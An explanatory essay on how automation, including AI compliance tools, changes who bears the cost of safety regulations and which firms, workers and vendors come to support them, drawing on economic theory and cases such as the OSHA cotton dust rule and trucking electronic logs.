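# How automation changes who pays for safety rules, and who supports them

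## What are compliance costs, and how can automation change who pays them?

A law requiring drivers to wear seat belts costs carmakers almost nothing, while a law requiring airbags in every car costs them money on each car they build. Both laws are meant to keep people alive in a crash, but they impose costs on different people, so a carmaker that must accept one of them has good reason to prefer the seat belt law.

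Compliance costs are what firms and other regulated parties spend to meet a rule. Groups have more reason to oppose a safety rule if they expect to pay for it themselves. Those expectations can change even when the law does not, because new technology can make a safety measure cheaper or hand the work to a machine that another company sells. Firms, workers and insurers may then change sides. Textile mills, trucking, cars, drugs and aviation offer cases for testing this idea. The same shift could happen with rules on artificial intelligence (AI), since AI systems can do part of the work those rules require.

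### Kinds of cost

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes guidance for officials who estimate what a rule will cost. The guidance (OECD, 2014) divides what regulated parties spend into two kinds. Administrative costs come from having to supply information or keep it ready for inspection, which includes preparing documents and reports, keeping records and dealing with the regulator. Substantive costs are the remaining direct costs, mostly those of changing the product or how the firm makes it. A builder who must fit double-glazed windows instead of single-glazed ones pays a substantive cost for the windows and an administrative cost for the certificate showing that they meet the standard.

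The OECD's definition of compliance cost also includes what government spends on administering and enforcing the rule. It is clearer who pays if the term covers only the regulated party's own spending, with taxpayers' money counted separately.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a legal working paper, uses the same distinction between administrative and substantive costs. One of its examples shows that the two can be hard to separate. Nuclear plants pay a premium for ordinary building materials because of rules on quality control and quality assurance, by one estimate 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel. That premium covers better materials as well as checks and the records proving they were done.

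The split matters because software that writes reports cannot make physical changes, such as installing a window. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, the law professor Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will bring the cost of compliance close to zero, but his prediction covers only paperwork and the judgment that goes into it, not the changes the law requires to products or conduct.

Unlike both of these kinds, opportunity cost is what a firm gives up because of a rule rather than what it spends. Examples are the factory extension it postpones because the money went on emissions equipment, or the sales a drugmaker loses while it waits for approval. Customers can lose too. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper on the European Union's data protection law, which found that the law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and cut the benefit that consumers got from apps by about a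 third. Automation does little to reduce some of these losses. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that filling in forms faster does not shorten a six-month wait fixed by law.

### Why the same rule weighs more on a small firm

Compliance costs also differ in how they grow with output. A fixed cost stays the same however much the firm makes, while a per-unit cost rises with each unit. Suppose a rule requires every manufacturer to run a safety test that costs $1 million, and to put a $50 part in each unit it sells. With a fixed cost *F*, a per-unit cost *v* and an output of *q* units, the burden on each unit is

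*F*/*q* + *v*

A firm that sells a million units pays $51 a unit, $1 for the test and $50 for the part. A firm that sells 10,000 units pays $150, $100 for the test and $50 for the part. The $99 difference comes entirely from the test. If a new testing method cuts the price of the test to $100,000, the large firm saves 90 cents a unit and the small firm saves $90.

### Who finally pays

The party that must comply with a safety rule may not be the one that bears its cost. A carmaker that has to fit airbags can raise its prices, and the share of the cost it recovers this way is called pass-through. If the airbag costs $50 and the price of the car goes up by $40, pass-through is 80%, and the carmaker bears the remaining $10.

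How high it goes depends on what buyers and sellers can do instead. In the textbook case of a competitive market where every seller faces the same per-unit cost, pass-through equals

*s*/(*s* + *d*)

Here *s* is the percentage by which sellers would cut output if the price they receive fell by 1%, and *d* is the percentage by which buyers would cut purchases if the price rose by 1%. With *s* = 4 and *d* = 1, the result is 80%, as in the airbag example. The firm bears more of the cost when buyers can easily go elsewhere. It also bears more when a rule applies to it but not to its competitors, because it would lose customers to them if it raised its price.

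A fixed cost, such as the $1 million test, does not change what one more unit costs to make, so it gives a firm no immediate reason to raise its price. The owners absorb it, at least until some firms leave the market or decide not to enter, and weaker competition lets prices rise. Owners therefore have more reason to oppose a fixed cost than a per-unit cost of the same total, unless they expect their firms to be among those that remain.

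Governments also shift costs. The OECD notes that when a regulator charges firms a fee to cover its inspections, the fee changes who pays for them but not the total cost.

### What automation does to a cost

Automation, meaning the use of machines or software for work that people did before, can act on a compliance cost in four ways:

- It can shrink the cost. A program that fills in an inspection form from records the firm already keeps saves a clerk's afternoon.
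- It can turn wages into equipment or software. Sensors on a chimney take over from the technician who used to collect samples.
- It can move the cost to another payer. An airbag needs no action from the driver, so the carmaker pays for protection that a belt leaves to the driver's habits; a firm that rents a compliance tool leaves the vendor to pay for building it.
- It can shrink the cost for some firms and not for others. A costly machine repays its price only if the firm has enough units to run through it.

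These effects often occur together, and firms often gain unequally because spending on wages has become spending on equipment. Suppose a rule requires an inspector to check each unit by hand at $50 a unit, so large and small firms pay the same per unit. Then a $5 million machine comes on the market that does the check for $10. It saves $40 a unit, so it pays for itself after 125,000 units. A firm that makes a million units buys it and cuts its cost to $15 a unit, including the machine. A firm that makes 10,000 units would save only $400,000, so it keeps paying $50. The rule now costs much less in total, but the small firm is worse off against its competitor than before.

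A vendor can close that gap. If it buys the machine and does the checks for a hundred small firms that make 10,000 units each, its own cost is also $15 a unit. With several vendors in the market, the price should settle not far above $15, but a single vendor could charge $49 and keep nearly the whole saving. O'Keefe and Frazier similarly worry that a handful of vendors of AI compliance tools with the power to set prices would reduce the savings and leave them mostly with richer firms.

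### Constituencies

A constituency is a group that has a stake in a rule and acts politically to win, keep, weaken or stop it. Not every group with a stake acts. Millions of car buyers may each pay $40 for an airbag and never write to a legislator, while a few carmakers that pay $10 a car will hire lobbyists.

Regulated firms are the obvious constituency, and the arithmetic above is a reason to count large and small ones separately. Workers have a stake when a rule protects them or requires someone to do the job they hold. Insurers pay claims after accidents, so a rule that prevents accidents can save them money at someone else's expense. Vendors sell the compliance tools that the rule obliges others to buy. Beneficiaries are the people the rule protects, such as passengers and patients, who are usually numerous and seldom organised. Regulators depend on the rule for budgets and authority,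 and they know more about how it works than almost anyone outside the industry.

Automation can change who is in these groups even if the law stays the same. When a machine replaces an inspector, the inspector loses a reason to defend the rule and the machine's vendor gains one.

### What American firms spend

For a long time economists had no good measure of total compliance costs, because rules come from federal, state and local bodies and differ by industry. Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, addressed this by looking at the work employees do. They estimated that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory work, a figure that O'Keefe and Frazier quote. In a later draft, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) give 1.34% as their most conservative measure and 3.33% as a broad one that includes tax compliance.

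Their method starts from O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation through a list of tasks. The researchers searched its 19,636 task descriptions for words such as "regulation" and for 34 further terms, then read the matches and threw out false ones, such as "codes" that meant computer code. That left 829 tasks. Each got a weight of up to 1, with lower weights for tasks that had other purposes besides compliance. Averaging over the tasks in an occupation gives the occupation a score. Compliance officers have the highest, 0.343, which means that by the conservative measure they spend about a third of their time on regulation proper. Finally the researchers applied the scores to government survey data on who works where, and at what wage, in about 1.2 million establishments between 2002 and 2014. For each one they computed

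100 × Σ(score × wages) / Σ(wages)

where the sums run over occupations. An imaginary firm with one compliance officer on $80,000 and nine other employees on $50,000 each, whose jobs involve no regulatory tasks, would come out at 27,440/530,000, or about 5.2%.

The measure rests on job descriptions and could easily miss what firms really do, so the researchers checked it against events. After Congress tightened credit card rules in 2009, the share rose sharply among card issuers and stayed flat among comparable lenders. In oil and gas extraction, it fell after a 2005 deregulation law and rose again after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. These tests make changes in the share more trustworthy than its level, which depends heavily on what counts as regulatory work. The conservative measure puts compliance costs at $79 billion for 2014. The broad measure, which also includes firms that sell legal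 and compliance services, gives $239 billion, or $289 billion with equipment. US business income taxes were $353 billion that year.

Newer OECD figures, from a similar method, are even higher. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity* (Andrews, Turban and Tyros, 2026) puts the US share at 4.0% of wages in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024. *Time for a regulatory reset* (Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban, 2025) converts the 2024 share into about $521 billion, or 1.8% of GDP.

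The share that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. If compliance were simply a fixed cost, the smallest firms would spend the largest share. In the final version of their study, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in April 2026, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic report that firms of about 500 employees spend a share 47% greater than the smallest firms do and 18% greater than the largest. The pattern is clear in finance, retail and other services, and weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

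Compliance costs seem to vary with firm size for two opposing reasons. Many rules exempt small firms or treat them lightly, so the burden grows as firms outgrow the exemptions. Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang (2024) observe in *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses* that some firms stay just under a threshold for this reason. But past a certain size, a firm can afford specialists and systems that do the work more cheaply than staff who do it alongside other duties. The 2023 draft found evidence for both causes, and none that the way inspectors treat large and small firms explains the pattern. Fixed costs therefore burden small firms mostly where the law doesn't exempt them.

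The index counts wages and, in one version, equipment. It excludes materials, such as the airbag itself, and payments to outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. The researchers defend leaving out those payments by citing industry surveys in which outside advisers accounted for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Those surveys date from 2006 and 2014, before firms could rent software that does much of a compliance officer's work. If a firm now dismissed its compliance staff and paid a vendor the same amount, its index would fall even though its costs had not.

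## Why would a firm support a rule that costs it money?

A rule that raises one firm's costs usually raises its competitors' costs too, and the whole industry may then charge more. If the price rises by more than the firm's own costs, the firm earns more under the rule and has a reason to support it. Economists developed this idea between the 1960s and the 1980s, mostly by studying American industries that had asked the government to regulate them.

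### Industries that ask for regulation

The best-known early statement of why industries seek regulation is *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. Only the state can tax people or forbid them to trade, and Stigler listed four benefits an industry might seek from that power: a subsidy, limits on the entry of new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or a public body that fixes prices.

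Stigler thought that firms with enough influence would usually prefer limits on entry to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that claim a share. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one.

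Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads but competed much less well on long routes. If the railroads influenced the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones, and they did. States where farmers owned many trucks had looser limits. A second test, on the dates when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results that Stigler called "not robust".

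In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese offer another explanation for the truck results. States with long rail hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They add that Stigler's claim fits later events badly. Industries opposed many of the environmental and consumer rules of the period, and by the early 1980s the US had removed many of the entry limits in airlines and trucking that he had used as examples.

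Stigler thought that an industry's largest firms do not always get what they want, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions that many rules now give small firms follow the same pattern.

### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of customers

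Consumers lose these contests even though they far outnumber producers. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains much of why. It shows that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together, although many social scientists had assumed they would. Each member of a group benefits from the result whether or not they contributed, so in a large group a self-interested member leaves the work to others.

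Suppose a rule raises the price of a product by $5 for ten million buyers, and five firms share the extra $50 million equally. If passing the rule takes $2 million of lobbying, any one firm would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Each buyer has only $5 at stake, and would keep it if somebody else's lobbying defeated the rule.

Small groups usually spend less than would be best for the group, and Olson found that their biggest members tend to pay more than their share. Large groups organise only if they can compel members to pay, as a union with compulsory membership does, or if they offer members a separate benefit that outsiders cannot get. Their lobbying is then a by-product of an organisation that exists for other reasons. A union of inspectors is therefore better placed to defend a rule than the passengers the rule protects.

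In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book he edited, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits each go to a few people or to many, and named the politics that each combination produces. He thought it much too simple to say that the regulated industry wins. DeLong (1982) reviews the book in *Models of Regulation*. The examples in this table come from a Stanford University lecture slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

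| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: closing loopholes |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: river and harbour works | Majoritarian politics: welfare increases |

Many safety rules begin as entrepreneurial politics, in which a few manufacturers would pay, the public would benefit, and a legislator or campaigner has to take up the cause. New technology can change this by creating a vendor whose machine every manufacturer would have to buy. That vendor has as much reason to lobby for the rule as the manufacturers have to lobby against it. If the manufacturers can also pass the cost on to millions of customers, hardly anyone with much at stake is left to object.

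Wilson's scheme works only if people can tell in advance who will pay. DeLong reports an objection from the law professor Peter Schuck that often nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will get the benefits. This is often the case when a rule and the technology for meeting it are both new.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He thought regulators made costly rules because they did not understand economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) recalls his surprise at finding that many of them understood it well, and that people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would get rid of a costly rule.

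The title of Bruce Yandle's 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists" refers to American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Politicians can repeat the Baptists' argument in public, and bootleggers have profits to spend on politics. When AI companies call for regulation, critics accuse them of acting as bootleggers.

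The two groups want different things from the law, and Yandle (1999) argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that the commercial side cares most about the details. Bootleggers would never back a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want fewer sellers, not fewer drinkers. One of his examples is a 1977 change to US air pollution law that required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers to clean their exhaust gas, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it. So did interests tied to the high-sulphur coal of the eastern states, because power stations could no longer avoid the cost of a scrubber by buying cleaner coal from the west.

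In another of his cases, a firm gained more from a rule than it lost. In the early 1990s Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. The same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit rose 81% from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. The company also employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own.

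Yandle also listed technological change among the things that can turn a rule's supporters against it. AT&T had long benefited from regulation that kept competitors out of its telephone business, but the same regulation barred it from newer fields. As microwave, computer and satellite technology developed, those fields came to offer more growth and profit than its protected business, and AT&T had less reason to defend its monopoly.

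### The condition for gaining from a rule

Weyerhaeuser gained because the rules restricted other sources of timber far more than its own. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this general strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising competitors' costs doesn't require a loss, since the firm can charge more immediately, and it can be profitable even if no competitor leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out competitors and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

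Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out when a rule pays. A group of firms gains if the price rises by more than the group's average cost does, holding its output constant. Suppose that a rule imposes a fixed cost *F* and a per-unit cost *v* on a firm that makes *q* units, and that the price rises by Δ*p*. The firm takes in Δ*p* × *q* more than before and spends *v* × *q* + *F* more, so it gains if

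(Δ*p* − *v*) × *q* > *F*

In a hypothetical example, a rule costs every firm a fixed $2 million plus $1 per unit. A large firm makes 1,000,000 units and a small firm makes 50,000. Customers need what the small firms make, so the price must rise until a small firm earns as much as it did before the rule. The small firm's fixed cost comes to $40 per unit, so with the $1 per-unit cost, the price must rise by $41. The large firm receives the same increase on each unit, or $41 million in total. After paying $1 million in per-unit costs and the $2 million fixed cost, it gains $38 million.

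Now suppose automation cuts the fixed cost to $100,000. The table shows how much the rule changes each firm's yearly profit, with and without automation. It also covers a market where the price cannot rise, perhaps because foreign competitors do not have to follow the rule.

| | Price rise | Large firm | Each small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price covers small firms' costs** | | | |
| No automation | $41 | +$38 million | 0 |
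| All firms automate | $3 | +$1.9 million | 0 |
| Only the large firm automates | $41 | +$39.9 million | 0 |
| **Price cannot rise** | | | |
| No automation | 0 | −$3 million | −$2.05 million |
| All firms automate | 0 | −$1.1 million | −$150,000 |

When small firms set the price, it rises enough to cover their fixed cost of complying with the rule. The large firm sells 20 times as many units as a small firm, so the higher price brings it 20 times that fixed cost in extra revenue. It pays the fixed cost only once, which leaves a gain of 19 times the cost. A tool that cuts the fixed cost for every firm therefore cuts the large firm's gain by the same percentage.

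Cheaper compliance therefore weakens both the small firms' opposition and the large firms' support, and the net effect depends on the market and on who gets the tools. Where the price cannot rise, every firm opposes the rule, and automation weakens that opposition. Where the price can rise, a tool that only the large firm can afford slightly increases that firm's support. If only the small firms had the tool, the price would rise by $3 and the large firm, still paying $2 million, would gain nothing.

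Automation can also give a firm a reason to support the rule. The large firm gains from the rule only if the price rises by more than $3 without automation, or by more than $1.10 with it. If the price rose by $2, the firm would lose $1 million without automation and gain $900,000 with it.

The example overstates the large firm's gain, because customers would buy less after a price rise of $41. Salop and colleagues show that the possible gain is greatest where customers have few alternatives. The example also assumes that enough small firms would leave the market or stay out of it for the price to rise. Salop and colleagues allow for this by treating the whole average cost of a firm outside the market as a cost that affects the price.

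Research has found that, in a competitive market, a rule can benefit a group of firms even if it raises only that group's costs. If the rule raises the cost of running their most expensive plants, the price rises on everything they sell, including what they make at lower cost in other plants. The rule then restricts output much as a cartel would.

#### Driving a competitor out

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, found that a firm can gain from a rule that raises fixed costs enough to force competitors out, even if its own cost rises as much as its competitors' or somewhat more. Suppose that a firm with a market to itself would earn $9 million a year, and that two firms sharing it would earn $4 million each. If a rule costs each firm $4.1 million a year, both would lose money by staying. One leaves, and the other earns $4.9 million a year, up from $4 million before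 the rule.

The firm that lobbied for the rule has an advantage in determining which firm leaves the market, because its competitor can infer that it would not have asked for the rule unless it meant to stay. If automation then cuts the cost of compliance to $1 million, both firms can stay and each earns $3 million. The firm that wanted the rule when compliance cost $4.1 million would now be better off without it.

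#### Paying for the rule

A firm that would gain from a rule still has to get it passed. Salop and colleagues treat this as an auction in which firms bid with lobbying, lawsuits, reports and campaign contributions. Firms that expect to lose money from the rule will spend up to that amount to stop it, so its supporters do best with a rule that raises the price and hurts others as little as possible.

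Firms that have not yet entered the market are the easiest to target. They have built no factories there and would lose little by staying out, so they spend little on opposing the rule, yet keeping them out raises the price as effectively as limiting an established competitor. Established firms therefore benefit from rules that apply only to new plants. Salop and colleagues did not test their model, and they wrote that such theories had been tested very little by 1984.

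### What workplace and pollution rules did to wages and profits

Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, looked for these gains in data on American manufacturing, studying the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A rule's direct effects include the costs it imposes on a firm, and its indirect effect is the advantage the firm gets when the rule burdens its competitors more.

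A rule may burden a firm's competitors more than the firm itself, either because they spend more per unit to comply or because the agency is stricter with them. Bartel and Thomas had found earlier that OSHA enforced its rules more intensively, per worker, against small and non-union firms. The EPA set tighter standards for new plants than for old ones, which burdened the growing industries of the southern and western states, the "Sunbelt". Bartel and Thomas therefore expected the rules to favor industries with large plants, many union members and many jobs in the Northeast and Midwest, the "Frostbelt".

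Their data covered about 120 industries from 1974 to 1978. They had no good figures for the cost of OSHA's rules, so they used the fines it imposed on each industry. For the EPA, they used what firms spent on running pollution controls. They then estimated how wages and profits varied with these measures, after allowing for other influences such as workers' education and how much a few firms dominated the industry. They also let the effect of regulation differ with plant size, union coverage and location.

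At the average level of OSHA fines, the estimates imply that regulation lowered wages by about 1.7% in an industry with no Frostbelt jobs and raised them by about 3.7% in the industry with the largest share, 94%. Union coverage mattered most for profits, which regulation lowered by about 8% in an industry with no union coverage and raised by about 5% in one where unions covered 90% of workers. Larger plant size helped profits only up to about 200 workers.

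In an industry with average plants, union coverage and location, wages rose by a little under 1% and profits fell by a little over 1%. Bartel and Thomas suggest that workers may have received most of the gain as higher pay. If so, unions had more reason than owners to defend these rules.

They overstated their evidence when they wrote that large Frostbelt firms were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small Sunbelt ones. They compared industries, so they could not see whether a large firm gained at the expense of a small competitor in the same industry. Fines are a rough stand-in for costs, and their data covered only the 22 states where OSHA handled enforcement throughout the 1970s. They doubted their profit figures and trusted the wage results more.

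Bartel and Thomas also measured who gained from regulation but didn't examine who lobbied for it. They cite other research on particular rules, including OSHA's limit on cotton dust in textile mills, where the indirect effects outweighed the direct ones.

### Ideology, reputation and public pressure

These theories explain support for a rule by who makes money from it. Critics object that the theories underrate conviction, reputation and public pressure. Wilson stressed that ideas shape regulation, as interests do, and thought that an agency's decisions depend a good deal on what its executives learned in college ten or twenty years earlier. Carrigan and Coglianese note the argument that people often join an agency because they believe in its mission.

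Voters too may be unwilling to support a policy that openly exploits their fellow citizens. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, credits this idea to the economist Ronald Coase, who suggested that people accept the harm they do to competitors in ordinary business, by contrast, because others usually gain more than the competitors lose.

Companies also respond to pressure. In 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit carbon emissions. The campaign group Friends of the Earth said that Shell had given in to the public. Yandle points to a commercial motive. A senior Shell executive said at the time that the company was promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, and a limit on carbon would have shifted demand from coal to gas. Both explanations fit Shell's decision, so we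 cannot tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

Defenders of the economic theories reply that public spirit alone does not explain how a law gets passed. Posner complains that the public interest theory of regulation contains no mechanism for turning a view of the public interest into legislation. Yandle argues that campaign money and moral argument succeed only in combination. A commercial motive also does not show that a rule is bad. Salop and colleagues accept that a rule can make consumers better off while raising some producers' profits.

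Yandle's reply weakens the theory, though. If a rule depends on moral arguments as much as on firms' financial interests, profit may explain which firms the rule exempts and what equipment it requires, but less about why the public wanted a rule at all. A theory that allows for both motives can also fit almost any case after the fact.

The support condition partly solves this problem, because a researcher can use it to work out who should gain from a rule before looking at who lobbied. If a firm backs a rule even though its price cannot rise enough to cover the cost of complying, higher prices do not explain its support. The firm may want to satisfy its customers or prevent a stricter law.

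## When does buying new equipment turn a firm into a supporter of a rule?

In June 1978 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, ordered American textile mills to cut the cotton dust in the air their workers breathed. The industry fought the rule to the Supreme Court and lost in June 1981. By 1984 mills had bought machines that met the rule, and the industry's largest firms had a stake in leaving it unchanged.

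### The cotton dust rule

Workers who breathe cotton dust for years can develop byssinosis, a disease that reduces lung function. The old limit allowed 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The new rule lowered the limit to 200 in yarn making, the dustiest stage, to 750 in weaving and to 500 in most other work. Mills also had to measure the dust, train their workers and give them regular medical checks. Some participants wanted a limit of 100 for yarn making, but OSHA refused because only some plants had met that limit, and only in some operations.

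Before the rule took effect, OSHA forecast that it would cost textile manufacturers $280.3 million a year in 1982 dollars, but they spent about $82.8 million. Both figures appear in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment review for Congress that compared OSHA's forecasts for eight rules with what happened afterwards.

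OSHA had assumed that mills would keep their old machines and add enclosures and ventilation. Mills did some of this, but many also replaced or rebuilt the machines because foreign competitors were taking their customers. The new equipment worked faster, took up less floor space, needed fewer workers, made better cloth and gave off less dust. OSHA knew that mills might modernise, but it had to convince judges that they could comply, and relying on proven methods was the safest way to do that. OSHA also overestimated how many workers breathed the dust.

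Modernisation makes the cost of such a rule hard to define. Suppose a machine costs $1 million and saves $800,000 in wages and floor space over its life. A mill that buys it only because of the rule spends $1 million but ends up $200,000 worse off. If the mill would have bought the machine anyway to keep up with competitors, the rule has cost it nothing.

The Office of Technology Assessment reports that serious lung disease fell from 20% of the workforce to about 1% as mills reduced the dust.

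### Why large mills came to have a stake in the rule

Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, accepted that the rule had improved workers' health and had cost much less than people expected. But he judged that the cost still far exceeded the value of the benefits, including the value workers placed on them, and that there were much cheaper ways to get similar results. He thought large firms were unlikely to campaign for a cheaper alternative, because they now had a vested interest in the original rule.

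The most likely reason larger mills supported the rule is that they had already paid for their equipment and many smaller mills had not. Suppose a mill makes 20 million pounds of yarn a year and needs $6 million of equipment, which will last ten years. The rule raises the price of yarn by 2 cents a pound because other mills must buy equipment too. The higher price brings the mill $400,000 a year, or $4 million over ten years. Leaving aside interest and running costs, the mill expects to lose $2 million, so it has reason to oppose the rule.

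Once the mill has bought the equipment, repealing the rule would not return the $6 million and could cost the mill its extra $400,000 a year. The mill now has reason to defend the rule, although neither the rule nor the price of yarn has changed. Running costs don't alter this if they come to less than 2 cents a pound, and modern machines may even lower them.

A mill's incentive to support the rule depends on having competitors that have not yet bought the equipment. If every mill already owned it, repeal would not make any existing mill's yarn cheaper to produce, so the early buyers would gain little from keeping the rule. They gain most while smaller competitors are still deciding whether to invest or close.

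During the debate over the rule, people worried that smaller mills would struggle to borrow the money and that the industry would shift towards modern plants. The Office of Technology Assessment found that these effects were modest, but Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995) concluded in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* that smaller firms had borne a disproportionate share of the burden.

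One study used the accounts of textile and clothing companies from 1974 to 1991. For each year, it compared the companies' revenue with their assets, equity and costs, allowed for import competition, and measured how close the year came to the best years in the period. Companies that stayed in business became more efficient after 1981, and large ones scored better than small ones. But without a comparable industry not covered by the rule, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the rule and how much from foreign competition. Large companies may also have been more efficient before the rule.

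### Vinyl chloride and the other forecasts

Manufacturers use vinyl chloride, a gas that can cause liver cancer, to make PVC plastic. In October 1974 OSHA cut the limit on workers' exposure from 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers argued that the rule would threaten most of their plants. OSHA published no cost estimate, but its consultant put the total at about $1 billion. A later survey of the industry found that manufacturers had spent between $228 million and $278 million. OSHA had allowed up to seven years for the engineering work, but the industry finished in about 18 months.

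One reason was stripping, a process that removes leftover vinyl chloride from the plastic. It came onto the market within a year of the rule, and no one had included it in the forecasts. Several manufacturers developed new production processes in this period that raised productivity and largely ended the need to clean reactors by hand, which had exposed workers to some of the highest concentrations of the gas. Stripping does not explain the whole difference, because much of the reduction in exposure came from measures OSHA had expected, such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation.

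The developers of the new processes also earned licence fees from them. A manufacturer in that position has an interest in the rule both as a firm that must comply and as a vendor to other firms that must comply.

The Office of Technology Assessment found a less consistent pattern across all eight rules. The amounts in the table are in dollars of different years, so they can be compared only within a row.

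| Rule and industry | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (chemicals) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million in total | New processes, and easier compliance than the industry predicted |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textiles) | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Mills modernised |
| Lead, 1978 (smelters that recycle lead) | $150 million of investment | At most about $20 million | Most smelters did not install the controls |
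| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went well below the limit |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (foundries) | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Foundries switched to resins with less formaldehyde |
| Grain dust, 1987 (elevators and mills) | $41.4–68.8 million a year | Unknown | Too little data |
| Power presses, 1988 (manufacturing) | $49–77 million a year, with larger savings | Little or nothing | Hardly anyone adopted the technology it allowed |
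| Window-cleaning and maintenance platforms, 1989 (tall buildings) | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $600,000 and a cost of $400,000 | Developers put up fewer tall buildings |

In three of the eight cases, industries met the rule for a quarter to half of the forecast cost. Lead smelters spent little because they relied on respirators and hygiene, and in 1994 the air in most plants still contained more lead than even the old limit allowed. Hospitals spent more than OSHA expected because many feared lawsuits and the effects of long exposure to ethylene oxide, a gas they used to sterilise equipment.

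OSHA underestimated what ventilation would cost the foundries that installed it, but it overestimated the total cost to foundries because most of them switched to new resins instead. Its forecasts were therefore least reliable where firms could change how they made things.

The eight rules are not a representative sample. The Office of Technology Assessment chose several because they were controversial or already well studied, and argued that including the hardest cases strengthened its finding that industries could usually cope. It picked only the power press and platform rules more or less at random, and neither was a rule that looked expensive but turned out to be cheap. The power press rule let manufacturers use a sensor to start a machine if an outside body certified the system. Potential certifiers feared lawsuits and saw little profit in the work, so almost no one used the technology.

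The lead case also shows how a smaller industry can benefit the firms that remain. Lead prices fell sharply after 1979, and many small smelters closed as they faced the costs of OSHA and environmental rules. The surviving firms could then run their plants closer to capacity, although low prices still forced them to cut costs.

### Electronic logs in trucking

The US government has limited truck drivers' working hours since the 1930s. Levinson's *'Data Driven' Review* notes that truckers, their employers and their customers have been getting around the limits ever since. Drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were so easy to falsify that drivers called them "comic books", according to Logistics Management's *Shippers urged to make operational changes*.

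An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and records when the truck is moving. Congress voted in 2012 to make ELDs compulsory, and the requirement took effect in December 2017, with an exemption for trucks with engines from before 2000. The requirement left the limits on driving hours unchanged but made them much harder to break.

Large carriers had campaigned for the mandate. *Carrier Alliance Pushing for Congress to Pass EOBR Mandate Next Year* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2010) reported that J.B. Hunt, Schneider National, U.S. Xpress, Knight Transportation and Maverick USA had formed an alliance in 2010 to support a bill. (The devices were then called electronic on-board recorders, or EOBRs.) Four of the five were among the ten largest US carriers of full truckloads. Maverick's chief executive said that devices were available from $300 to $400, and that anyone who found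 this too expensive probably should not be running a truck. The bill also barred courts from using the recorded data for anything except checking driving hours, unless the truck's owner agreed.

Larger companies were also divided. In 2010 the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade group, still wanted the devices to be voluntary for most carriers, though it later championed the mandate. *OOIDA Not Throwing In ELD Towel* (Cullen, 2016) reports that the chairman of the Truckload Carriers Association, another trade group, said its members had once opposed the technology, then tested and adopted it. He now welcomed a court ruling for "helping to level the playing field".

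That ruling went against the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses and had argued that the devices violated drivers' constitutional right to privacy. In June 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal (Lockridge, 2017, *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear ELD Challenge*). OOIDA described the mandate as "large, economically motivated entities using the government to impose their will" on small businesses.

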